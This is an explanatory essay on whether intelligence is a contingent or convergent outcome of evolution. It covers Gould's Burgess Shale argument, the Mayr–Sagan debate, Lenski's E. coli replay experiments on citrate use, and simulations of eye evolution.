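# Contingency versus convergence in the evolution of intelligence

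## What do contingency and convergence mean, and what counts as intelligence?

Biologists, philosophers and astronomers have long disagreed about how likely intelligence was to evolve on a planet with life. On one view, human intelligence depended on a series of particular events, such as the survival of one obscure group of animals or the extinction of another, and would almost certainly not evolve if the history of life were repeated. On the opposing view, physics and natural selection allow only a few good solutions to common problems, so separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones, including intelligence. Biologists call the dependence on particular events *contingency* and the repeated, independent evolution of similar traits *convergence*. The dispute bears on how unusual humans are and on whether other inhabited planets, if there are any, are likely to have anyone capable of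 answering a signal.

Four scientists set the terms of the debate. Stephen Jay Gould (1941–2002), a palaeontologist at Harvard, argued in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that if the history of life started over, nothing like human beings would evolve again. Ernst Mayr (1904–2005), an evolutionary biologist and ornithologist at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion by counting the lineages that never became intelligent. Simon Conway Morris (born 1951), a Cambridge palaeontologist, did the early work on Canada's Burgess Shale fossils that Gould's book relies on, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the wider record. The University of Cambridge's *Simon Conway Morris*, a profile marking his 2026 Templeton Prize, summarises his view that even high intelligence may be a regular product of evolution. Carl Sagan (1934–1996), an astronomer at Cornell with some background in genetics, thought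 that many different evolutionary routes might lead to a species able to build radio telescopes. Mayr and Sagan (1996) debated the question in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*.

### A short timeline of life

The dates below are the ones Mayr and Sagan used in the mid-1990s, except the date for the start of the Cambrian, which is the standard geological figure. Researchers have since revised several of these dates, but the order of events has not changed.

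| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.6 billion | The solar system forms |
| 3.8 billion | First cells, all of them prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) |
| 2 billion | Living things have filled the atmosphere with oxygen |
| 1.8 billion | First eukaryote, a complex cell with a nucleus; animals, plants and fungi all descend from eukaryotes |
| About 540 million | The Cambrian period begins; most major animal groups enter the fossil record around this time |
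| Over 200 million | First mammals |
| 65 million | An asteroid or comet strikes Earth; the dinosaurs die out |
| 15–20 million | What Mayr called "higher intelligence" begins in one order of mammals, the primates |
| 5 million | The human and chimpanzee lineages separate |
| Under 3 million | Brains start to enlarge in the human lineage |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* has its enlarged cortex |

For more than half of this time, prokaryotes were the only living things. The dispute is over which rows of the table would also appear in a second history of life.

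### Contingency

Gould made contingency central to his work but never formally defined it. The word commonly means either dependence on something else or accident, and Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) observe in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that he often conflated the two meanings. They cite the philosopher John Beatty for an interpretation that combines them: an outcome is contingent if it depends on a history that did not have to happen.

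By that standard nearly everything in biology is contingent, so the definition is too broad to be much use on its own. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, therefore distinguish two kinds of contingency. An outcome is *merely contingent* if it depends on an event that might not have occurred, however probable that event was. Life on Earth depends on nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), but some studies suggest that asteroid impacts create them readily. If so, they are probably common in the universe, and depending on them does not make life much less likely. An outcome is *radically contingent* if it depends on events that are unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories of life. Gould placed the rise of the mammals in this category. Mammals diversified after a collision removed the dinosaurs. If they needed that collision, and few other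 histories contain one like it at a similar moment, then mammals as we know them are radically contingent, and so are people. The opposite is a *robust* outcome, which lineages can reach from many starting points and along many paths.

The distinction between contingency and convergence depends on how often something happens across whole histories of life, which is easily confused with how often it happens in a single lineage. Suppose a history contains *n* independent lineages, each with a small chance *p* of evolving some trait. The chance that the trait appears at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, the trait appears in about one history in a thousand when there are a thousand lineages, and in about 63 per cent of histories when there are a million. A trait can therefore be very unlikely in any given lineage and still be common on planets with life. For Powell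 and Mariscal, a key question in the debate is whether one history of life is big enough to make improbable outcomes probable.

Outcomes are contingent or robust only relative to a stated starting point. Suppose that large brains evolve in nearly every history that already has animals. Large brains are then robust, given animals. But they would still be rare among living planets if only one such planet in a million ever evolved eukaryotic cells, whose origin Mayr described as an astonishing and unique event. Similarly, Powell and Mariscal judge complex eyes to be robust once light-sensitive cells exist, but leave open whether light-sensitive cells would themselves evolve again. Conway Morris thinks that evolution, once under way, tends towards intelligence, yet he has written that "we can still be alone", because the conditions for life to begin may be so narrow that it began nowhere else.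 Some apparent disagreements in this field arise because people have chosen different starting points.

Contingency is also different from unpredictability, although Gould tended to illustrate one with the other. Powell and Mariscal imagine an observer in the late Cretaceous, the last age of the dinosaurs, who knows enough to predict the impact, the extinctions and the spread of mammals. The rise of the mammals would still be just as contingent, because being able to predict it would not make such impacts more common across alternative histories.

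Contingency is also compatible with strict physical determinism, in which every event has a sufficient cause. If determinism is true, rerunning history from exactly the same state would reproduce every detail, including human beings, and would teach us nothing. A more informative experiment would change something small at the start and see whether the same outcomes follow. Even a deterministic system can be extremely sensitive to such changes.

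Blount and colleagues use "determinism" in a milder sense, for the systematic pressure of natural selection towards variants that suit their environment. Mutation and genetic drift, the random rise and fall of variants in a population, work against repeatability. The *adaptive landscape* is a common picture of how these forces interact. It is a map on which each point is a possible genotype and the point's height is that genotype's fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill. On a landscape with one peak, populations end up in the same place wherever they start, but when there are many peaks, the one a population climbs depends on where it starts and which mutations come first. Selection alone therefore does not guarantee a repeatable result. Much of the dispute about intelligence amounts to a disagreement about the shape of the landscape, which nobody can survey.

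### Convergence and its relatives

*Homology* is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The bones in a dolphin's flipper correspond to those in a human arm because both animals descend from an early four-limbed vertebrate. *Convergence* is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating, drum-like membrane more than 20 times, on their wings, legs and bodies. Vertebrates evolved an ear with a similar structure through very different developmental mechanisms. An organ can be both homologous and convergent. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor, but those forelimbs evolved into flippers independently in each lineage.

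*Parallelism* is the repeated origin of a trait in lineages that share the developmental machinery producing it. Sticklebacks, small fish that colonised many isolated glacial lakes, have repeatedly reduced their pelvic armour, and Powell and Mariscal trace the repetition to the switching off of one inherited gene, *Pitx1*. Distinguishing parallelism from convergence matters for the larger argument because this repetition is good evidence of what sticklebacks will do in a lake but poor evidence of what would evolve on a planet without them.

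*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reviews a century of attempts to separate parallelism from the rest of convergence and concludes that the cases form a continuum. Distant relatives sometimes share a mechanism, as when the same single amino acid change affects pigmentation in beach mice and mammoths, while populations of one species sometimes reach the same trait through different genes. Scossa and colleagues, like Blount and colleagues, therefore use "convergence" for every independent origin of a similarity. In that broad sense, C4 photosynthesis, a modified way for plants to capture carbon dioxide, has converged at least 61 times, through different enzymes, biochemical pathways and leaf anatomies. A count of origins doesn't show how much the lineages had inherited in common, so anyone using convergence as evidence has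 to find that out separately.

Distantly related organisms can also inherit the same genetic control machinery for features that differ in form. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (McCune and Schimenti, 2012) describes this as *deep homology*. Eyes are the classic example. Vertebrates have a single-lens eye and flies have a compound eye with many facets, yet versions of one gene, *Pax6*, regulate the development of both. In the best-known demonstration, described in the article *Primer and interviews*, researchers activated the mouse gene in fly tissues that do not normally form eyes, and extra eye facets grew there.

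Biologists often explain such cases by a precursor, perhaps a type of cell, that the common ancestor possessed and later lineages built upon. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (Jiang, Pennell and Sallan, 2026) offers an alternative. Its simulated organisms have 50 regulatory genes. A list *X* records how active each gene is, a table *C* records the effect of each gene on each trait, and a lineage is perfectly adapted when *CX* equals the list of ideal trait values. If selection acts on only a few traits, many combinations of gene activity satisfy the equation, and lineages settle on different ones. As the number of traits under selection approaches the number of genes, the possible combinations narrow towards a single one, and lineages that began far apart end up close together. Two complex organs could therefore share gene activity because there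 are few ways to build them, even if they had no ancestral organ in common. The model assumes that all the lineages have the same regulatory genes, so shared history remains part of the explanation, and the effect weakened when Jiang and colleagues let *C* evolve as well.

Lineages that face the same problem may also solve it differently. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs in dead wood, dig down to them and pull them out. Woodpeckers use their beaks and tongues, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long thin finger. Whether this counts as a repetition depends on whether we compare ways of life or anatomy.

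### Three things people mean by intelligence

A similar ambiguity affects the word "intelligence", which covers at least three outcomes in this debate.

*Complex cognition* is flexible learning, planning and problem solving that goes beyond fixed responses. Researchers have reported it in some birds, mammals and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). Mayr granted "some intelligence" to ravens, parrots, monkeys, apes, porpoises and carnivores, but was doubtful about cephalopods.

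*Technological intelligence* is the ability to build a technical civilization. Sagan's test for such a civilization was whether it could build and operate radio telescopes. Mayr usually wrote of "high intelligence", meaning the kind a species needs to found any civilization, which is a less demanding standard. He counted at least 20 human civilizations in the past 10,000 years, only one of which developed radio. Since the same species founded all of them, a difference in brains presumably doesn't explain why the Sumerians, for example, never developed it.

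The most demanding outcome is a *humanlike body or mind*. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson published "The Non-prevalence of Humanoids". Sagan summarised the reasoning of that period as an argument that human beings required an enormous number of individually unlikely steps, that the same steps will not recur elsewhere, and that there is therefore no intelligence elsewhere. He objected to the final inference because a search for signals is a search for functional equivalents of humans, which might live in the sea or the air and have any shape or chemistry.

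If technology requires complex cognition, a humanlike species with radio telescopes can be no more probable than a species of any kind with radio telescopes, which can be no more probable than complex cognition. Evidence that a narrower outcome is likely therefore supports the broader ones, but the reverse need not hold. Clever crows help to show that complex cognition can arise in more than one lineage, but they barely change the odds of radio astronomy. Gould could be right that *Homo sapiens* would never evolve again, and Sagan could still be right about the telescopes.

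### One history of life

Powell and Mariscal describe the test that would settle the matter, which is to observe many independent histories of life, each with different starting physical conditions and a different order of mutations, and count how often each outcome appears. We have only one history to observe. Its millions of lineages are poor substitutes for separate trials because they all inherited their basic chemistry from common ancestors, and animals share much more than that.

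Because we know of only one history of life, even the sample size is debatable. Mayr counted species. He estimated that as many as 50 billion had existed and that one had founded a civilization, which made high intelligence look almost impossibly rare. Sagan counted planets instead, and the only planet known to have life had produced a technological species well before its sun will burn out. Mayr conceded that it is always difficult to extrapolate from a single instance, and Sagan said much the same of his own argument that life begins easily.

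A trait that has appeared only once is especially hard to interpret, because it may have needed an extraordinary accident or it may be something that most histories would eventually produce. Powell and Mariscal warn against inferring radical contingency from a single origin, but it is no safer to infer that the trait was likely to evolve.

Because researchers can't rerun the whole history of life, some rerun evolution on a small scale with microbes or computer programs. It is unclear how far their results apply to the evolution of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Other researchers treat each case of convergence as a natural experiment that has already been repeated. This method covers the right timescales, but researchers can never be certain that the repeats are independent. Powell and Mariscal concede that, without life from another planet for comparison, nobody can rule out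 that some unnoticed shared inheritance produced the repetition.

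## What did Gould claim would happen if the history of life ran again?

In *Wonderful Life*, Gould (1989) imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some moment in the past, erasing everything that came afterwards and playing it again. If each replay closely resembled the original, then what happened more or less had to happen. Gould expected every replay to turn out quite differently, and he thought the chance that one would contain "anything like human intelligence" was vanishingly small. Powell and Mariscal call his general position the *radical contingency thesis*, which holds that most large-scale outcomes of evolution are radically contingent. They take it to cover life as a whole, not just animal anatomy.

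### The argument from the Burgess Shale

Gould's main evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia just over 500 million years old. Mudslides there carried sea animals into a stagnant basin, where even their soft parts fossilised. The American palaeontologist Charles Walcott discovered the bed in 1909 and classified its animals as primitive members of familiar groups. From the early 1970s, Harry Whittington of Cambridge and his former students Derek Briggs and Conway Morris re-examined the fossils and concluded that many fitted no familiar group.

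The arthropods, the phylum (major division of animals) that includes insects, spiders and crabs, have three basic designs today, and the extinct trilobites had a fourth. Gould estimated that the Burgess Shale contained all four and at least 20 more. Eight other animals seemed to belong to no known phylum. One, *Opabinia*, had five eyes and a nozzle on the front of its head. Another, *Anomalocaris*, was a swimming predator about two feet long that crushed its prey in a circular jaw. Gould concluded that the range of body designs, which palaeontologists call *disparity*, was greatest near the beginning of animal life. Later seas held more species but fewer designs, because most of the early ones had died out.

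Whether such losses make history unrepeatable depends on why some designs survive. Suppose ten designs out of a hundred survive. If they survive because they are the best ten, the same ten will survive in every replay. If they survive by luck, any of more than 17 trillion possible sets of ten could survive, and each replay will almost certainly produce a different one.

Gould favoured luck as the explanation for which animals survived, mainly because nobody could have predicted the survivors. *Marrella*, the most common arthropod in the Burgess Shale, belonged to a line that died out. *Sanctacaris*, known from only half a dozen specimens, belonged in his view to the group that includes spiders. Penis worms (priapulids) were far more numerous in the deposit than bristle worms (polychaetes), yet zoologists know only about 15 living species of penis worm and some 8,000 of bristle worm. Gould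 also distrusted explanations made up afterwards. The jaw of *Anomalocaris* could not close completely, and we could use this to explain its extinction, but we would probably be crediting the same jaw if the animal had flourished. Conway Morris, later his chief opponent, wrote in 1985 that an observer in the Cambrian would presumably have had no means of predicting which animals would succeed.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Powell and Mariscal note that it infers what caused the extinctions from what an observer could have known. Espesset (2023) similarly objects in *Contingency versus inevitability* that survival in a crisis might have depended on small differences that fossils might not show. Gould admitted that he did not know for sure whether the extinctions were a lottery. The Burgess Shale records a single moment, so it contains almost no evidence of how or when the lost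 groups disappeared. He suggested looking instead at echinoderms, the phylum of starfish and sea urchins, whose hard skeletons have left a better record. They once had 20 to 30 basic groups and now have five. If the lost groups vanished during mass extinctions while still abundant, that would be strong evidence that luck played a large part. If they dwindled at different times, that would be evidence against luck. Gould did not know which had happened.

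After the extinctions, selection can only modify the lineages that remain, so the loss of a lineage also rules out everything that might have descended from it. Gould illustrated this with *Pikaia*, a ribbon-shaped animal about two inches long. It was then the earliest known member of the chordates, the phylum that includes the vertebrates. Gould did not claim that *Pikaia* was our direct ancestor, but chordates seemed rare enough in Cambrian seas to have died out easily. If they had, there would have been no fish, mammals or people.

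Gould writes in his preface that anything like human intelligence would almost certainly not reappear. Later in the book he is more cautious. He doubts that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again in a million replays, but on whether self-conscious intelligence "in any form" was predictable, he writes, "I simply do not know." His argument supports only the more cautious version. If the chordates had died out, human beings could not have evolved, but a descendant of an arthropod or a mollusc might still have become intelligent.

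### Did the Cambrian really have so many designs?

Palaeontologists have since reclassified many of the strange animals as early relatives of living groups. *Opabinia* and *Anomalocaris*, for example, are now classed as *stem* arthropods, meaning that they branched off after the arthropod line had separated from other living phyla but before the last common ancestor of today's arthropods. If the supposed failed phyla were early members of successful ones, there may have been fewer designs that could have survived or died out by luck.

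Powell and Mariscal reply that the reclassification leaves the dispute unresolved. It relies on cladistics, which groups organisms by the newly evolved features they share and leaves out the odd combinations of features that interested Gould. Cladistics therefore shows how the animals were related but not how varied they were. Powell and Mariscal add that a narrow range of early designs would not help Gould's opponents either, because selection could not then have picked the best designs from a wide range.

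They are right about classification, because an animal with five eyes and a nozzle is just as peculiar if it is distantly related to the lobster. Their point about competition supports Gould less, because he wrote that if life had started with a handful of simple designs, any replay would follow the same basic course. A narrower beginning would therefore remove much of his reason for expecting very different replays, even if it did not show that the best designs won.

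The size of the original range also depends on how one measures it. Gould counted arthropod designs mainly by how their segments group into body regions, which biologists emphasise because it separates the major groups that survived. He acknowledged that a palaeontologist living in the Cambrian would have had no reason to emphasise it, and that modern crustaceans alone vary more in size and way of life than all the Burgess arthropods. But he thought the objection weak because he could find no other anatomical standard that made the early arthropods look less varied.

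### Fishes, dinosaurs and other turning points

Gould's argument extended beyond the Cambrian. He described seven moments when history might have gone differently, from the origin of complex cells to the origin of our own species.

One of Gould's examples was the move of vertebrates onto land. Most fishes have fins supported by thin parallel rays, which could not carry the body's weight out of water. The lobe-finned fishes, a small group that includes lungfish and coelacanths, had fins with a strong central axis, which later evolved into the main bones of arms and legs. This kind of fin must have evolved for some use in the water, perhaps for pushing off the bottom. Gould thought that if these fishes had died out, only insects and plants would have lived on land.

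Gould also pointed to the end of the dinosaurs. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years but stayed small and showed no trend towards larger brains. Gould saw no reason this should have changed without an impact from space. He concluded that dinosaurs would probably still dominate the land and that consciousness would not have evolved.

Mass extinctions matter to Gould's argument because they can change which traits are useful. Diatoms, which are single-celled planktonic algae, survived the extinction that killed the dinosaurs much better than most other plankton. Researchers whom Gould cites attribute this to the diatoms' ability to form dormant spores, which evolved to cope with seasonal nutrient shortages. Mammals may have survived because they were small, and they were probably small because dinosaurs already occupied the niches for large animals. In both cases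 the trait that saved them had evolved for an unrelated reason, so their earlier success or failure would have been a poor predictor of whether they would survive.

### Identical starts and altered starts

In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) finds two claims in Gould's writing about contingency. The first, which Beatty calls *unpredictability*, is that the same ancestors in the same environment can evolve in different directions. He attributes this to random mutation and the order in which mutations arise. The second, *causal dependence*, is that the outcome depends on what came before. Gould thought evolution was unlike a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. For example, whales and fish both lack legs, but whales have small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked.

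Gould makes both claims when he describes the replay. In one passage the tape plays again from "an identical starting point". In another he writes that altering an early event "ever so slightly" would send evolution down a different channel. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* (2017), Beatty argues that only the identical start suits the Burgess argument. If two replays begin in exactly the same state, any difference in their outcomes must arise by chance along the way. Sensitivity to small changes would explain how that difference grew, but not where it came from. Altering the start would also miss the point. A replay that began just after the death of *Pikaia* could show that no vertebrates follow, but not whether its survival had been lucky. Gould's own version begins with all the Burgess animals still alive.

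Under strict determinism, an identical replay would repeat the original. *Replaying the Tape of Life*, an essay by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, suggests three ways around this problem. One could deny determinism and appeal to quantum mechanics, although Wagenmakers is unsure how much quantum events could affect something like an asteroid strike. One could change the starting point too slightly for a human observer to notice. Or one could ask how plausible human intelligence would have seemed to an observer at the start. Powell and Mariscal avoid the problem by comparing many possible histories instead. That approach seems more useful for estimating how common intelligence is, even if it departs from Gould's wording.

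Beatty's distinction also shows a limit of the dinosaur example. In Beatty's interpretation of an identical start, the environment presumably changes in the same ways at the same times in every replay. The asteroid would then always arrive, and small animals might always have the advantage. The example is good evidence that the rise of the mammals depended on the impact, but not that replays from an identical start would diverge.

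*Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* argues that Gould's conclusion requires the contingency to come from particular kinds of process, not just sensitivity to earlier events. For example, random mutations could alter the details of every species without affecting which body designs survived.

### Broad channels and interesting details

Gould accepted that physical law limits what can evolve. He suspected the chemistry of the early Earth made the origin of life almost inevitable. Large organisms need different shapes from small ones because volume increases faster than surface area as a body grows. Animals that move about tend to have matching left and right sides. But he thought these laws set only broad limits. They might lead to symmetrical animals with repeated parts, but they do not determine that those animals will be arthropods or vertebrates, let alone primates. He wrote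 that "almost every interesting event" was a matter of contingency.

Powell and Mariscal object that Gould never explains why universal limits on living things should be less interesting than the details. They point out that Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin had once criticised other scientists for similarly admitting that a rival explanation exists but allowing it to explain only things that do not matter. Conway Morris did much the same from the other side, accepting that contingency is real but calling it trivial.

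Foote (1998) argues in *Contingency and Convergence* that the disagreement comes partly from comparing contingent details with inevitable general properties. Cone snails, which stun their prey with toxins, might not evolve again, but predators on the sea floor probably would. One of Gould's own examples shows the same pattern. After the dinosaurs died, mammals became the main large predators of Europe and North America. In South America, then an island continent, giant flightless birds did at least as well as the local marsupials. Large land predators evolved both times, but Gould treated South America as a natural replay with a different winner. That is fair, although the competitors were different too.

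Foote proposes measuring how contingent a property is by comparing how long conditions have allowed it with how long it has existed. A long delay before it appears suggests contingency. By this measure, reefs are moderately contingent, since they often take millions of years to return after an extinction, and consciousness is highly contingent, because it is so recent. The result for consciousness depends heavily on when conditions are taken to have first allowed it. If consciousness requires a large brain, conditions did not allow it until large brains existed, and the delay is much shorter.

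### What the thesis predicts about repetition

Under his radical contingency thesis, Gould expected evolution to repeat itself where lineages inherit the same developmental machinery. Crustaceans, for example, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs by using pathways they already shared. Powell and Mariscal call such cases *Gouldian repetition*, because the machinery behind them could easily have been different. Critics have often misread the thesis as predicting that evolution never repeats itself. Powell and Mariscal cite George McGhee, who wrote a leading review of convergence, as attributing this view to Gould and then refuting it.

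The thesis also allows very general features to recur almost anywhere. Gould would probably have accepted that fast swimmers on another planet would have streamlined bodies, since the physics of moving through fluid would be the same there. According to Powell and Mariscal, he would not have expected the specific elements of animal body plans to reappear wherever complex life evolves. The strongest evidence against him would therefore be a detailed structure that evolved repeatedly, without shared machinery to explain it, under conditions that are likely to occur in other histories. But one such structure would refute only part of the thesis, which is about evolutionary outcomes in general. Intelligence could be an exception even if Gould was right about almost everything else.

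## What happens when evolution is rerun in laboratories and computers?

Gould thought nobody could replay the tape of life. Biologists have since done so on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which breed quickly and can survive freezing. Conway Morris, in *Evolution* (2010), calls this work our best approximation to rerunning the tape.

In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues distinguish three kinds of experiment. In a *parallel replay*, researchers start several identical populations in identical conditions and see whether they diverge. This tests what Beatty called unpredictability. In an *analytic replay*, researchers thaw samples from different dates in one population's past and let each evolve again. This comes closest to Gould's thought experiment, because it restarts evolution from real points in a history whose outcome is known. In a *historical difference experiment*, populations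 that have already evolved apart enter the same new environment. This tests causal dependence, because any lasting differences must come from their separate pasts or from chance.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The longest parallel replay began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes the design. The populations started out genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the cells go through six or seven generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population, which they can later revive. The bacteria do not exchange genes and each population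 has its own flask, so differences can arise only through mutation, genetic drift and selection. The populations have now passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. All became much fitter in these conditions, quickly at first and then more slowly. They all evolved larger cells and faster growth, and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes mutated in all twelve populations, although most genes had not changed in any of them.

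But the populations also diverged. Even when the same gene mutated in several of them, the exact change to the DNA was rarely the same. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Small differences in fitness have persisted, which suggests to Blount and colleagues that the populations are climbing different peaks on the adaptive landscape. After 2,000 generations, changes in fitness varied about a hundred times more between populations on the unfamiliar sugars maltose and lactose than on glucose. One population split into two types before generation 6,000, and the two have coexisted ever since. One type grows faster on glucose, while the other scavenges from neighbours that starve and burst.

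### How one population came to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which keeps iron dissolved so that the cells can absorb it, and has about twelve citrate molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* has the enzymes to digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present, and microbiologists have long treated this inability as a defining trait of the species. Before Lenski's experiment, scientists had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could take in citrate with oxygen present.

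In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from its sample frozen at generation 33,000. The new culture turned cloudy within three weeks. Tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* growing on citrate, and DNA sequencing later confirmed that they belonged to that population. A weak citrate user had appeared by generation 31,500. Its stronger descendants became the majority shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew to several times its previous size.

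In a 2008 paper reprinted in Blount's dissertation, Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations. Citrate use might require one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or it might require a more ordinary mutation that could occur, or have an effect, only in cells that had already acquired certain others. Analytic replays can distinguish between these explanations. Early and late samples should be equally likely to produce citrate users if only one rare mutation was needed, but late samples should be more likely to if earlier mutations mattered.

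In replays of *E. coli* evolution, bacteria from later generations were more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that replays from 270 clones produced 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 of the clones, all of which dated from generation 20,000 or later. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations.

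Even with the right history, citrate use remained unlikely. Of the 189 clones from generation 20,000 onwards that the researchers could place on the population's family tree, only 12 produced a citrate user. Eight of the 12 came from the branch where citrate use had first evolved, although that branch supplied only 37 of the 189. Blount, Barrick and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the branches separated and another within the successful branch.

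The mutation that finally produced citrate use duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which put a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a genetic switch that works in the presence of oxygen. The ability to use citrate was very weak at first, and further copies strengthened it. When the researchers put many copies of the new arrangement into the original ancestor, it grew poorly on citrate, whereas a cell from the successful branch grew strongly with the same copies.

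Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. According to the 2018 review, they found that it would have given the ancestor a slight advantage. Early in the experiment, however, mutations that improved glucose use benefited other cells so much that a rare citrate user could not have competed. Those same mutations then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly beneficial again after further mutations, some of which seem to have helped cells feed on acetate, a by-product of glucose metabolism. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* also traces the change to feeding on acetate. By then large improvements had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to become better at using citrate.

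### Did citrate use need a special history?

A team including Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde of the University of Idaho challenged this interpretation. The team selected directly for citrate use and obtained new mutants without waiting tens of thousands of generations. If *E. coli* can evolve the ability quickly when selection favours it strongly, the long delay in Lenski's experiment may reflect the experimental conditions more than the bacterium's ability to evolve the trait. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) restate their side of the dispute and note that no other population in Lenski's experiment has since evolved citrate use, which gives the impression of contingency.

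Blount and colleagues reply briefly in the 2018 review that isolating the additional mutants took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection", and that these conditions were very different from those in which Lenski's populations evolved. They do not dispute that the mutants exist.

Measurements from the 2012 genome study suggest how both sides could be right. When Blount and colleagues gave a single copy of the new arrangement to a cell from the successful branch, its descendants did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and even then they grew erratically. In Lenski's experiment, fresh glucose arrives every 24 hours, and the mutation gave its carriers an advantage of only about 1 per cent. It should help bacteria much more if they are left with citrate for several days. Citrate use therefore seems to be highly contingent under Lenski's conditions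 and much less so under direct selection. The replays still show that earlier mutations changed the odds, but not that citrate use would be equally hard to evolve elsewhere.

### Replays from different pasts

The 2018 review surveys 51 studies of 17 species. Parallel replays were used in 35 studies, historical difference experiments in 14 and analytic replays in only five (a few studies used more than one design). Replicate populations usually improved in broadly the same direction. As in Lenski's flasks, they were most alike in overall fitness, less alike in the traits that produced it and least alike in their mutations.

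Selection sometimes erases the effects of history. One team took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each and let them evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose. The clones initially differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants soon reached similar fitness. In other experiments the differences lasted. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* reports that how the bacterium adapts depends on its genetic background. Blount and colleagues tentatively conclude that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their past environments differed.

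One of the analytic replays bears on Gould's argument from the Burgess Shale. Researchers revived four clones from an early stage of another of Lenski's populations. Two lineages were competing at that stage, and the one that later died out was fitter at the time, so a prediction based on fitness would have been wrong. The replays showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. They were hard to identify beforehand but did have an advantage, which weakens Gould's inference from unpredictability to luck.

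Repetition and contingency can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports frequent contingency in the same populations that evolved in parallel. In that paper, a mutation counts as contingent if its benefit depends heavily on an earlier mutation. If nearly every population acquires the earlier mutation, nearly all may then acquire the contingent one.

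### Digital organisms

Some researchers replay evolution with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. This lets them control all the conditions and reconstruct a lineage's history perfectly. Blount describes a 2002 study in which Yedid and Bell found that programs with no evolutionary history reached many different well-adapted end states, even in an extremely simple environment, and that these outcomes did not repeat. As the programs accumulated history, they became more confined to particular end states.

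This is consistent with the finding that history makes bacteria less likely to converge, because that finding compares lineages with different histories, not replays from a shared starting point. A long history narrows a lineage's options, so replays from the same late point tend to have similar outcomes, while lineages with different long histories tend to evolve differently because they have different options left.

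Blount concludes that contingency can also produce repeated outcomes, as in Gouldian repetition, because past accidents may have eliminated most of the alternatives. Blount argues that a repeated outcome in a small experiment must be the fittest one available in that environment to be good evidence that selection dominates. Researchers can seldom establish this, since they would need to know the fitness of outcomes that no population has reached.

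### Eyes in simulated animals

Replays can also vary the problem that evolution has to solve. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved eyes in simulated animals, or *agents*, which were simple spheres moving through a virtual world. An agent's genes set the number and position of its eyes and the number of light receptors in each. In every generation, each agent learned a task from scratch by trial and error, using a small neural network as its brain. The agents that performed best then shaped the next generation's genes. Every population began with variants of an agent with one eye and one receptor. The researchers ran each task five times with different random numbers.

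In the first task, agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. By generation 50, they had typically evolved seven eyes spread around the body, each with four receptors. In the second task, agents had to pick out a "food" sphere from similar-looking "poison" ones, and they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Changing the task was enough to make populations with the same starting point evolve very different eyes.

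In another experiment, Tiwary and colleagues kept the two forward-facing eyes and at first let only pupil size evolve. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which sharpened the image but let in little light. After 30 generations, the researchers also allowed material in the eye to change shape and bend light. Performance initially dropped, but after about generation 50 the agents evolved focusing lenses, and their pupils widened again. These results are averages over five independent runs. The team also varied the size of the agents' neural networks and found that larger ones improved performance only if eyesight became sharper too.

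These results are good evidence that function limits the form of an eye, but weaker evidence about the role of history. The genes directly specified traits such as the number of eyes, whereas real genes act through development. The programmers also decided in advance which parts could change, so the runs could not show whether light receptors or transparent tissue would have evolved. Because all the populations started from nearly the same primitive agent, the experiment did not test whether lineages with different pasts would evolve the same kind of eye.

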